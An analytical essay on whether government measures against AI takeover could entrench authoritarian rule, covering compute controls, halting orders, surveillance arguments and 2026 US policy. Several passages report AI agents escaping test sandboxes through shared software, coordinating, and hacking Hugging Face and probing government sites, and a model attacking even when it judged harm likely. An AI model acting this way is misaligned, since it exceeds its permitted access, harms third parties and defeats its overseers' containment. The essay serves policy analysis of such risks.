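# Could state efforts to prevent AI takeover produce authoritarian lock-in?

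## What AI takeover and authoritarian lock-in mean, and why governments are acting

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people they were built to serve. Authoritarian lock-in is repressive rule by a few people, so entrenched that neither their subjects nor outsiders can realistically end it. A preventive measure is any law, order, agency or treaty whose stated purpose is to stop AI takeover. Such measures could contribute to lock-in because they give officials power over a technology that many people and businesses now rely on, and officials can use that power in ways the measures' authors never intended.

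According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of climate change, pandemics or advanced AI could lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement could easily exploit. 80,000 Hours shares this concern, but it also thinks the world might need international institutions with strong enforcement powers to deal with such threats. It says it does not know how to weigh that need against the risk of totalitarianism.

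### What would count as a takeover

The definition sets several conditions, and most alarming news about AI meets only one or two of them. Control has to last, so a program that breaks into a company's servers and loses access a week later doesn't qualify. Control also has to extend to human affairs such as government, money and armed force. And it has to be against people's will, which rules out a city letting software run its traffic lights, because the city chose to delegate the task and can take it back.

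A dictatorship that relies on obedient AI counts as authoritarian lock-in, provided that nobody can remove the dictator. It is not an AI takeover, because a human still gives the orders. An AI takeover does not require malice or consciousness. An AI system could meet the definition while pursuing a mundane goal, if keeping humans from interfering helped it reach that goal.

### Abuse, reversible repression and lock-in

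Critics of a new state power often say the government will abuse it. Abuse can mean three very different outcomes, and a drafter needs to know which one they mean.

The mildest case is a single abuse of power. In September 1971, a White House unit that President Richard Nixon's aides had set up to stop leaks burgled a California psychiatrist's office. The burglars wanted material to discredit a patient, Daniel Ellsberg, who had given the press a secret history of the Vietnam War. After the burglary came to light, a judge threw out the government's case against Ellsberg in 1973, and a jury convicted Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman over the break-in the following year. The abuse was serious, but the courts and the press were still able to deal with it.

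Repression that lasts for years but can be reversed is a different matter, because the regime has disabled the institutions that would normally correct it. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years but, as 80,000 Hours notes, murdered about a quarter of the population in that time. Vietnam's army drove them from the capital in January 1979. Ending such a regime does not undo the harm. A short tyranny can kill more people than a long one, so a measure that carries no risk of lock-in may still carry a risk that no legislature should accept.

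Lock-in is the third outcome, and no known regime has met the definition. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and Soviet rule lasted 74, from 1917 to 1991. 80,000 Hours groups the causes of such endings into three: war or competition with other states, resistance at home, and leaders dying and being replaced by successors with different aims. So far, at least one of these has always occurred eventually. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi state, while the Soviet Union collapsed largely from within, after a new generation of leaders loosened its controls.

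Calling a regime locked in is always partly a forecast, so nobody can confirm it while the regime still stands. North Korea may already be locked in. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, and few outsiders would now risk a war to remove it. But an observer in Moscow in 1980 could have said much the same about the Soviet Union, and would have been wrong within about a decade. It is more practical to ask which routes to political change remain open (elections, courts, revolt, foreign pressure, the death of the leader) and whether a given measure would close any of them. The fear that advanced AI could close several at once has made the old question of lock-in urgent again.

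The nearest term in the literature is "stable totalitarianism", which 80,000 Hours uses for a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia. Authoritarian lock-in is broader because it also covers regimes that repress their opponents without trying to control every part of life. It requires that people have no way out, but sets no minimum number of years.

### Frontier models, compute and why chips are easier to count

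A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model produces useful text, computer code or actions. A model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and visiting websites, is called an agent. "Frontier" is a relative term, which makes it hard to write laws about frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was among the most capable in July 2026. By late August, OpenAI was predicting in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities. A rule for frontier models may therefore cover a handful of companies when it passes, while the abilities that worried lawmakers spread well beyond them.

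Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a company runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they can perform at most 10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure will be lower, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long it ran them can therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of any model it trained. This is why lawmakers like the compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies.

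Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical objects. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, their orders and shipments leave records, and large numbers of them need buildings with a great deal of electricity and cooling. A trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so no count of copies is ever certain. When one of its research models misbehaved in July, OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). The company could do this because the model had never left its control, but nobody could do the same to a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

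But regulators can't tell from the count what the chips are doing, since the same hardware can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Better training methods also get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Both problems give regulators a reason to inspect what the machines are running, which can reveal a good deal about the people who use them.

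### The three families of preventive measure

The first family of measures is monitoring developers and users. Officials may require a company to report what it is training, to let outsiders test a model before release, or to admit inspectors to its offices. They may also require it to check who its customers are or keep records of what they ask a model to do. The difference matters a great deal for civil liberties, because a duty on a few large developers affects very few private citizens, whereas a duty to record users' requests could affect almost everyone.

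A government can control compute by restricting chip exports, licensing large data centres, keeping a register of who owns the hardware, or building checks into the chips. At first, these measures fall on manufacturers and a small number of big buyers. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the smaller the buyers the controls would have to cover.

Emergency powers let officials act fast when they believe something has gone wrong. The central one is the halting order, a government order to stop training, releasing or running an AI model. Because the order is meant to be fast, an official usually acts first and a court looks at the evidence later, if at all. At the time it is issued, an order against an escaped AI agent would look much like an order against a service that the opposition uses to organise.

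### What moved governments in 2026

Some of the pressure came from the companies. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that in June a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic's reason was that its models were increasingly able to design their own successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a 10 June interview. In Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), he proposed that government should be able, "in a narrow way", to block the deployment of unsafe technology.

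In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and it had left off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. Many of the tasks may have had no solution, since OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet through a piece of shared software, which they also used to leave one another messages. They then looked for the answers elsewhere and settled on Hugging Face. From 10 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to get into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)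 reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." The intrusion grew over the following days.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant.

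OpenAI called the affair "an unprecedented cyber incident" and, in August, a "warning shot". It was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and they lost their access once people noticed them. Yet AI systems had escaped a controlled environment, worked together and broken into another company without any human telling them to, which is a good part of what a takeover would require. Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident, although two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

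In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic judged its own incidents to be narrow because each involved a single copy of Claude that kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide its actions. But in the same assessment, when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

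Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, a "kill switch" bill was before the public (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). The issue reached the wider public in September, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and his post warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives" went viral. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet through a vast network of hijacked computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day, and both companies promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also endorsed the essay. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then asked the government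 for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries like China, compulsory testing of frontier models, and a power to block those that prove unsafe. These measures include compute controls, monitoring and something very close to a halting order.

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the appeal as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. That suspicion is reasonable, because a company that asks for regulation may well expect to be one of the few that can afford to comply with it. But a voluntary slowdown has two weaknesses, which strengthen the argument for having the state impose one. No company can be sure that its rivals will hold back too, and companies that agree to hold back together may be breaking the law. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), four paying subscribers soon filed a proposed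 class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of violating antitrust law by coordinating.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had reached public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no change to SEC systems. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education site and failed. It also found other rogue activity on federal and state sites, but could not clearly trace some of that activity to OpenAI.

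Hours later OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that in its incident report OpenAI tied the pause to an event separate from the website visits, the escape of a research model from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Three days after the pause the company announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

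President Donald Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promise internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, an independent external auditor and a committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would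 reduce the risks.

The accord gives the state no new power over anyone because it is voluntary, so it falls outside the definition of a preventive measure. That may change, as its signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but several states were already moving ahead on their own.

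## Tracing the path from a safety measure to lasting repression

A law against AI takeover does not lead straight to authoritarian lock-in. Suppose a legislature lets a new agency inspect large data centres and halt any training run that might produce an uncontrollable model. Four links connect that law to lasting repression:

1. The government creates the power. The law passes, and the agency gets the staff and equipment to use it.
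2. The power's scope grows, meaning that it spreads to people, technologies or purposes beyond the original ones. The agency might start asking cloud companies what all their customers are running, and pass the answers to the police.
3. Someone captures the power, which means turning it to their own ends. A president might halt an AI service because the opposition runs its campaign on it.
4. Nobody can remove the power or the people who hold it, because every route to political change is closed.

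These links can be called creation, scope growth, capture and permanence. People who argue about the danger often disagree about only one of them, so it helps to identify which.

### Multiplying the links

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The probability of the whole chain is the product of four of them:

P(lock-in through the measure) = P(creation) × P(scope growth, given creation) × P(capture, given both) × P(permanence, given all three)

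If the steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. These numbers are illustrative and not based on data. For a bill that is certain to pass, the probability of creation is 1, which doubles the result to 1 in 100.

Even that figure may overstate how much risk the law adds. A faction strong enough to capture the new agency could perhaps have captured the army or the tax office instead, in which case some of the risk would exist without the law. A drafter needs to know the difference between the risk of lock-in with the law and the risk without it.

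Halving the probability of any link halves the overall probability, so a drafter with limited time should work on whichever link is easiest to halve. Some links could be underestimated by a larger factor than others. Creation, at 0.5, can be at most twice as likely as assumed, whereas capture, at 0.1, could be ten times as likely.

| Link | Illustrative value | Whole chain if this link were certain |
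|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Scope growth | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Capture | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Permanence | 0.2 | 0.025 |

With these numbers, someone who thinks the risk is much higher than 1 in 200 has to argue mainly that capture and permanence are more likely, while someone who thinks it is much lower can dispute any step, because one nearly impossible step makes the whole path nearly impossible.

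The formula is exact only if each probability is conditional on the earlier links. It is easy to use general rates instead, which can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose half the countries considering such a law have strong courts and a free press, and half do not. The probabilities of scope growth, capture and permanence are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.05 in the strong half, and 0.8, 0.18 and 0.35 in the weak half. The averages are still 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. But if the probability of creation is 0.5 everywhere, the probability of the whole chain is 0.0001 in the strong half and 0.0252 in the weak half. The average is about 0.013, two and a half times the original 0.005, and almost all of it comes from the countries with weak institutions.

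A crisis can also make several steps on the path more likely at once. After a frightening AI incident, legislators are more willing to create a power, judges are slower to restrain it, and voters are more willing to let it stay. But one step can also make another less likely, since visible growth in a power's scope may alarm people enough to stop a capture that would otherwise have succeeded.

A measure can also lead to lasting repression without passing through every link. A legislature may write a power so broadly that it could be abused without being expanded, and a would-be dictator could use a halting order exactly as Parliament or Congress passed it. The four-link product leaves these cases out, so it underestimates the total lock-in a measure could cause.

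### Bostrom's case for stronger policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason for creating such powers despite the danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

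Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the scenario, a ban on nuclear physics would fail because scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery. Nobody could round up all the glass and metal either. Threats of punishment would stop most people, but not those who would destroy a city even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

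The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

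- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation if they could.

Bostrom sees little hope of changing everyone's motives, so he concentrates on the other two features. Preventive policing would deal with dangerous individuals. Global governance would restrain dangerous states and compel reluctant states to police their own people. In his view, if a biotechnology were deadly enough, a country that refused mass surveillance out of respect for privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates.

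To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He arrives at the $140 by supposing that cameras, storage and computing will get cheaper, and he does not estimate the cost of any real system.

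He adds that the system would probably pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement. This makes it look affordable, but a government that counts on those savings plans from the start to use the tags against crimes such as burglary, not only to prevent the end of civilisation.

Bostrom concedes that better social control could help despots survive rebellions, and that people who think everything is on the record may stop saying anything unconventional. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit an experiment that showed a better way. He also admits that the hypothesis, taken alone, would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else.

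Bostrom's argument about timing makes it harder to keep such measures temporary. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance system, so states would have to build one beforehand and keep it on standby. Bostrom accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it, but says designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk by replacing a worse one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. Assessing that claim requires comparing the risk with and without the project, which the four-link product alone does not do.

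The paper is about technology in general, and AI is only one of the possible black balls it mentions. Its argument for monitoring individuals applies to AI takeover only if individuals can build the dangerous system. As long as training a frontier model takes so many chips that they are hard to hide, inspectors can monitor a few large sites instead of everyone's home.

### Objections to Bostrom

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is mainly about the capture link. It argues that Bostrom assumes a state able to reduce catastrophic risk would do so. It says that nothing in his proposal keeps the surveillance state to its purpose, and that every ambitious group would try to seize it. Governments already bend to special interests. Most countries, for example, still pay farm subsidies that economists have long criticised. The essay adds that such a state would first have to keep itself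 in power, which would give it a motive to crush dissent and hold back any technology that might create rivals, while developing dangerous weapons of its own.

Farm subsidies are good evidence that capture is common, but they are not lock-in. If capture includes such mild cases, its probability should be well above 0.1, and the probability that capture becomes permanent should be correspondingly lower. Raising the first probability without lowering the second would exaggerate the risk of lock-in.

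Some readers replied that the essay misreads Bostrom. He says surveillance would be necessary if certain black balls exist, and he calls this only a *pro tanto* reason for it, which other reasons may outweigh. 80,000 Hours also thinks it is a mistake to portray him as an advocate of a global surveillance state. The essayist responded by citing the policy summary at the start of Bostrom's paper, where he writes that a general defence against some black balls would require worldwide real-time surveillance. That claim is conditional, so anyone who quotes it in support of a real law still has to show that the condition holds.

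The author also questioned whether anyone needs to create the power at all, since better vaccines or protective equipment might deal with an engineered disease. A commenter replied that a disease these measures could stop would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any real technology is a black ball. Another commenter argued that if the danger is unusually high only for a limited period, unusually strong powers over particular activities could be temporary too.

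In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether engineers could avoid scope growth and capture by designing "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. By "provably" he means with very strong safeguards, including mathematical proofs where possible. He is encouraged by how badly people have designed surveillance in the past, usually with little outside oversight and no competition, because obvious improvements remain untried. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much these organizations know about them.

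That comparison is less reassuring than it might be, because it involves companies and agencies in a country with strong institutions, including working courts, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that most of the risk lies where institutions are weak. Nielsen's notes also leave the design for later work.

### Caplan on fear as a cause of tyranny

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan sets out his worry about fear-driven policies and asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. He attributes their end to new leaders who were unwilling to keep ruling by terror, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He does not think the regimes collapsed because their policies failed, since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and the reforms came later,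 when conditions were better.

If a totalitarian state stays open to the world, its future leaders may therefore lose faith in the system, but if it shuts the world out, it falls behind stronger neighbours. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem because it would have no neighbours, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world. In the scenario he finds particularly frightening, exaggerated fears of doomsday become the justification for world government, which then turns totalitarian. His chapter's main example is environmental disaster.

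Caplan argues that better surveillance would help root out dissent but probably wouldn't make a regime last longer, because totalitarian regimes were already stable while their leaders remained committed. The main danger to them was a secret sceptic who rose to the top, and Caplan worries more about technologies that could identify such people or keep a dictator alive. An AI treaty that included every country could therefore do more to make repression permanent than a monitoring scheme inside one country.

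Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. If those were the only two possible futures, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state, since 0.2 × 25% is 5% and the other future adds almost nothing. Caplan does not make this calculation, but it shows how heavily his estimate depends on political unification. He describes his numbers as guesswork that helps to clarify debate.

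Bostrom objected to the capture link in correspondence that the chapter records in a footnote. He suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that a world government would begin democratically, but thought it would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian later, with no free countries left as a safety valve. Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might conquer the rest. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so.

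80,000 Hours reaches a lower estimate by multiplying three probabilities: a 25% chance that future technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try to use it that way, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The product is about 0.3% over roughly the next century. Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, or about 0.5% a century if spread evenly, so the two guesses are fairly close. However, they measure somewhat different things, and Caplan expects any world government to take centuries to emerge. 80,000 Hours also counts every route to stable totalitarianism, and captured safety institutions are only one of them. Its figure for success is low partly because it expects people to resist, so the estimate would be too low if it led everyone to stop worrying.

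Caplan concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He thinks people reach that conclusion too easily, because few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. In a post for Econlib later that year (2008), he wrote that the thought of campaigns against climate change or asteroids leading to totalitarianism had never kept him awake, and that readers whom his chapter had frightened about their own future were taking him too seriously.

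### Applying the argument to compute

People who want to slow AI down sometimes argue that a delay hardly matters in the long run compared with a large risk of catastrophe. Critics of strict compute control reply that this depends on how AI is slowed. Whoever controlled the world's AI chips would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and so many people need the chips. Setting up such controls while democracy is declining would make their capture more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago.

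Governments have monitored uranium for decades without becoming tyrannies, but this is weaker evidence for the safety of AI controls than their supporters often suggest. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, and an inspector can rule out bombs without knowing anything about the homes and factories that use the electricity. To rule out dangerous uses of AI chips, an inspector may have to examine the work the chips are doing, including lawful and private work. This concern about scope growth would be much weaker if engineers found a way to check for dangerous uses while keeping everything else private.

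The argument is also weaker against milder controls. Critics of a draconian regime can consistently accept some export restrictions, or a rule that sellers of computing power must know who their customers are. Some people who take AI takeover seriously agree that controls could lead to lasting repression, but think milder ones might not work. They argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not stop North Korea and that data centres can be smaller than weapons plants, so an effective AI treaty would need more intrusive powers than the nuclear one.

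Others doubt that a worldwide power will ever exist. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats an earlier argument that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to obey it. The United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, and would not want to open their advanced systems to foreign inspectors. If ten governments each had an even chance of joining and decided independently, the chance of all ten joining would be about 1 in 1,000. But governments see much of the same evidence, and an incident that frightened one would probably frighten the others, so the real chance could be far higher. The objection also does not rule out national powers, which need no treaty.

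*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues both that a successful global pause is unlikely and that the machinery to enforce one would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny".

Matthew Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, though he admits he is uncertain. As training becomes cheaper, more people can break the ban, and every country has a strong economic reason to let them. The distrust caused by the pause might persist even after it ended.

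One commenter answered that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. This is an objection to scope growth, since it assumes the power would lapse when it became too intrusive. Barnett replied that totalitarian government is not a remote possibility, because about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. His figure shows that many governments do not need their people's consent, but those governments might still refuse to enforce a ban on a technology that could make them rich. The commenter also pointed out that a pause could do most of its good without being indefinite, and Barnett had already said he was much less certain of his case against a brief pause.

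In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. He recommends acting early, through measures that would keep that option open with relatively little sacrifice today. An early measure could also reduce the risk of repression if it spared a country from writing a much broader law during an emergency.

A small safety measure may grow. Matthew Barnett notes that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, imposed after the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. The case is evidence that temporary measures can outlast their deadlines, but Germany remained a democracy throughout, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone would capture such measures.

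## Listing the powers in current laws and proposals

Whether a power can spread or fall into the wrong hands depends on details that a bill's title rarely reveals. Two laws may both let a government "block unsafe models" when one needs a judge's approval and the other only a minister's signature. Seven questions bring out such differences:

1. What can officials see? A duty to report training runs exposes a company, while access to its servers may expose everyone who uses them.
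2. What can they stop? It could be a release, a training run, or a service that millions of people already depend on.
3. Who decides? It matters whether the president can dismiss that person at will.
4. On what evidence? "Unacceptable risk" is much easier to assert than a failed test.
5. For how long?
6. With what appeal? A court that rules after a year is little help to a company whose product lasts six months.
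7. How much is secret?

The answers affect one another. A right of appeal is worth little to a company that cannot see the evidence against it.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on cyber security, on 2 June 2026. The order defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking abilities, whether or not the model might escape its developer's control. The order therefore falls outside the definition of a preventive measure, but it is the main federal text on reviewing frontier models before release.

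The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model met the threshold without learning how officials set it.

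The government also helps choose the trusted partners, which gives it real power because early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank or a security firm. The order has no end date, and it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a firm left off the list cannot use it to challenge its exclusion.

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the administration soon used one of them.

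### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and reported that the restriction applied worldwide and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

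Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, such a letter imposes a licence requirement under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on selling sensitive civilian technology abroad. The government usually publishes these requirements for a whole class of goods, but a letter lets it impose one on a single company without publishing anything. The rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The essay leaves open whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

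The letter is worrying on most of the seven questions. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, although he cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. He imposed them "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

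The Commerce Department made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Export control law is weakest on appeals, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still ask the bureau to reconsider, or argue in court that the action is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute. Anthropic might have had a good case that the ban went beyond the statute, because it is unclear what counts as an export, but a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the ban.

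Political pressure could work faster. On 18 June a congressional letter described the action as an apparently significant new use of export law and put questions to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 26 June he let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5. His letter that day also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

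An official used a power over foreign trade to remove a product from American users as well, and the company regained its market after promising to cooperate on future releases. This was scope growth, because Congress wrote the law with exports in mind. The removal was reversed within three weeks, which counts against reading it as a step towards lock-in.

### Does a developer already need approval?

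In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that a licensing law would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". This seems to contradict an order that explicitly rules out licensing.

The order is voluntary and cannot be the legal basis for a compulsory licence, but one company did need a licence for 18 days under export law. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, and described the beginnings of a regime in which the government controls the release of frontier models. OpenAI's arrangement fits the voluntary scheme, which provides for choosing partners jointly, but any company that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models two weeks earlier had a strong reason to volunteer.

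Hashim and colleagues are therefore right about how the administration behaved in June, but their phrase implies a more settled legal position than the documents support. No federal statute requires developers in general to get approval before a release. Any company that has sought approval since 30 June most likely did so under the voluntary scheme, while another export letter remained possible. A licensing law would formalise this practice and also create a new legal duty.

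A company under informal pressure may be worse off than one under a harsh statute. If an official suggests delaying a model and the company agrees, there is no order for a judge to strike down. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private firms to suppress someone's speech, but a plaintiff has to prove the coercion, and a company that hopes for government contracts may prefer not to sue. So although a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal would give the state more formal power, it could make abuse less likely than it is now.

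### The September order, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed another order along with the voluntary accord. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", for which Trump prefers "Super Intelligence". Drafters should be careful with this change because "superintelligence" already has a narrower use. Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning a future kind of AI, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) explains that the accord applies the term to AI in general. A law that used the word without defining it could be read as covering almost nothing or as covering an ordinary chatbot.

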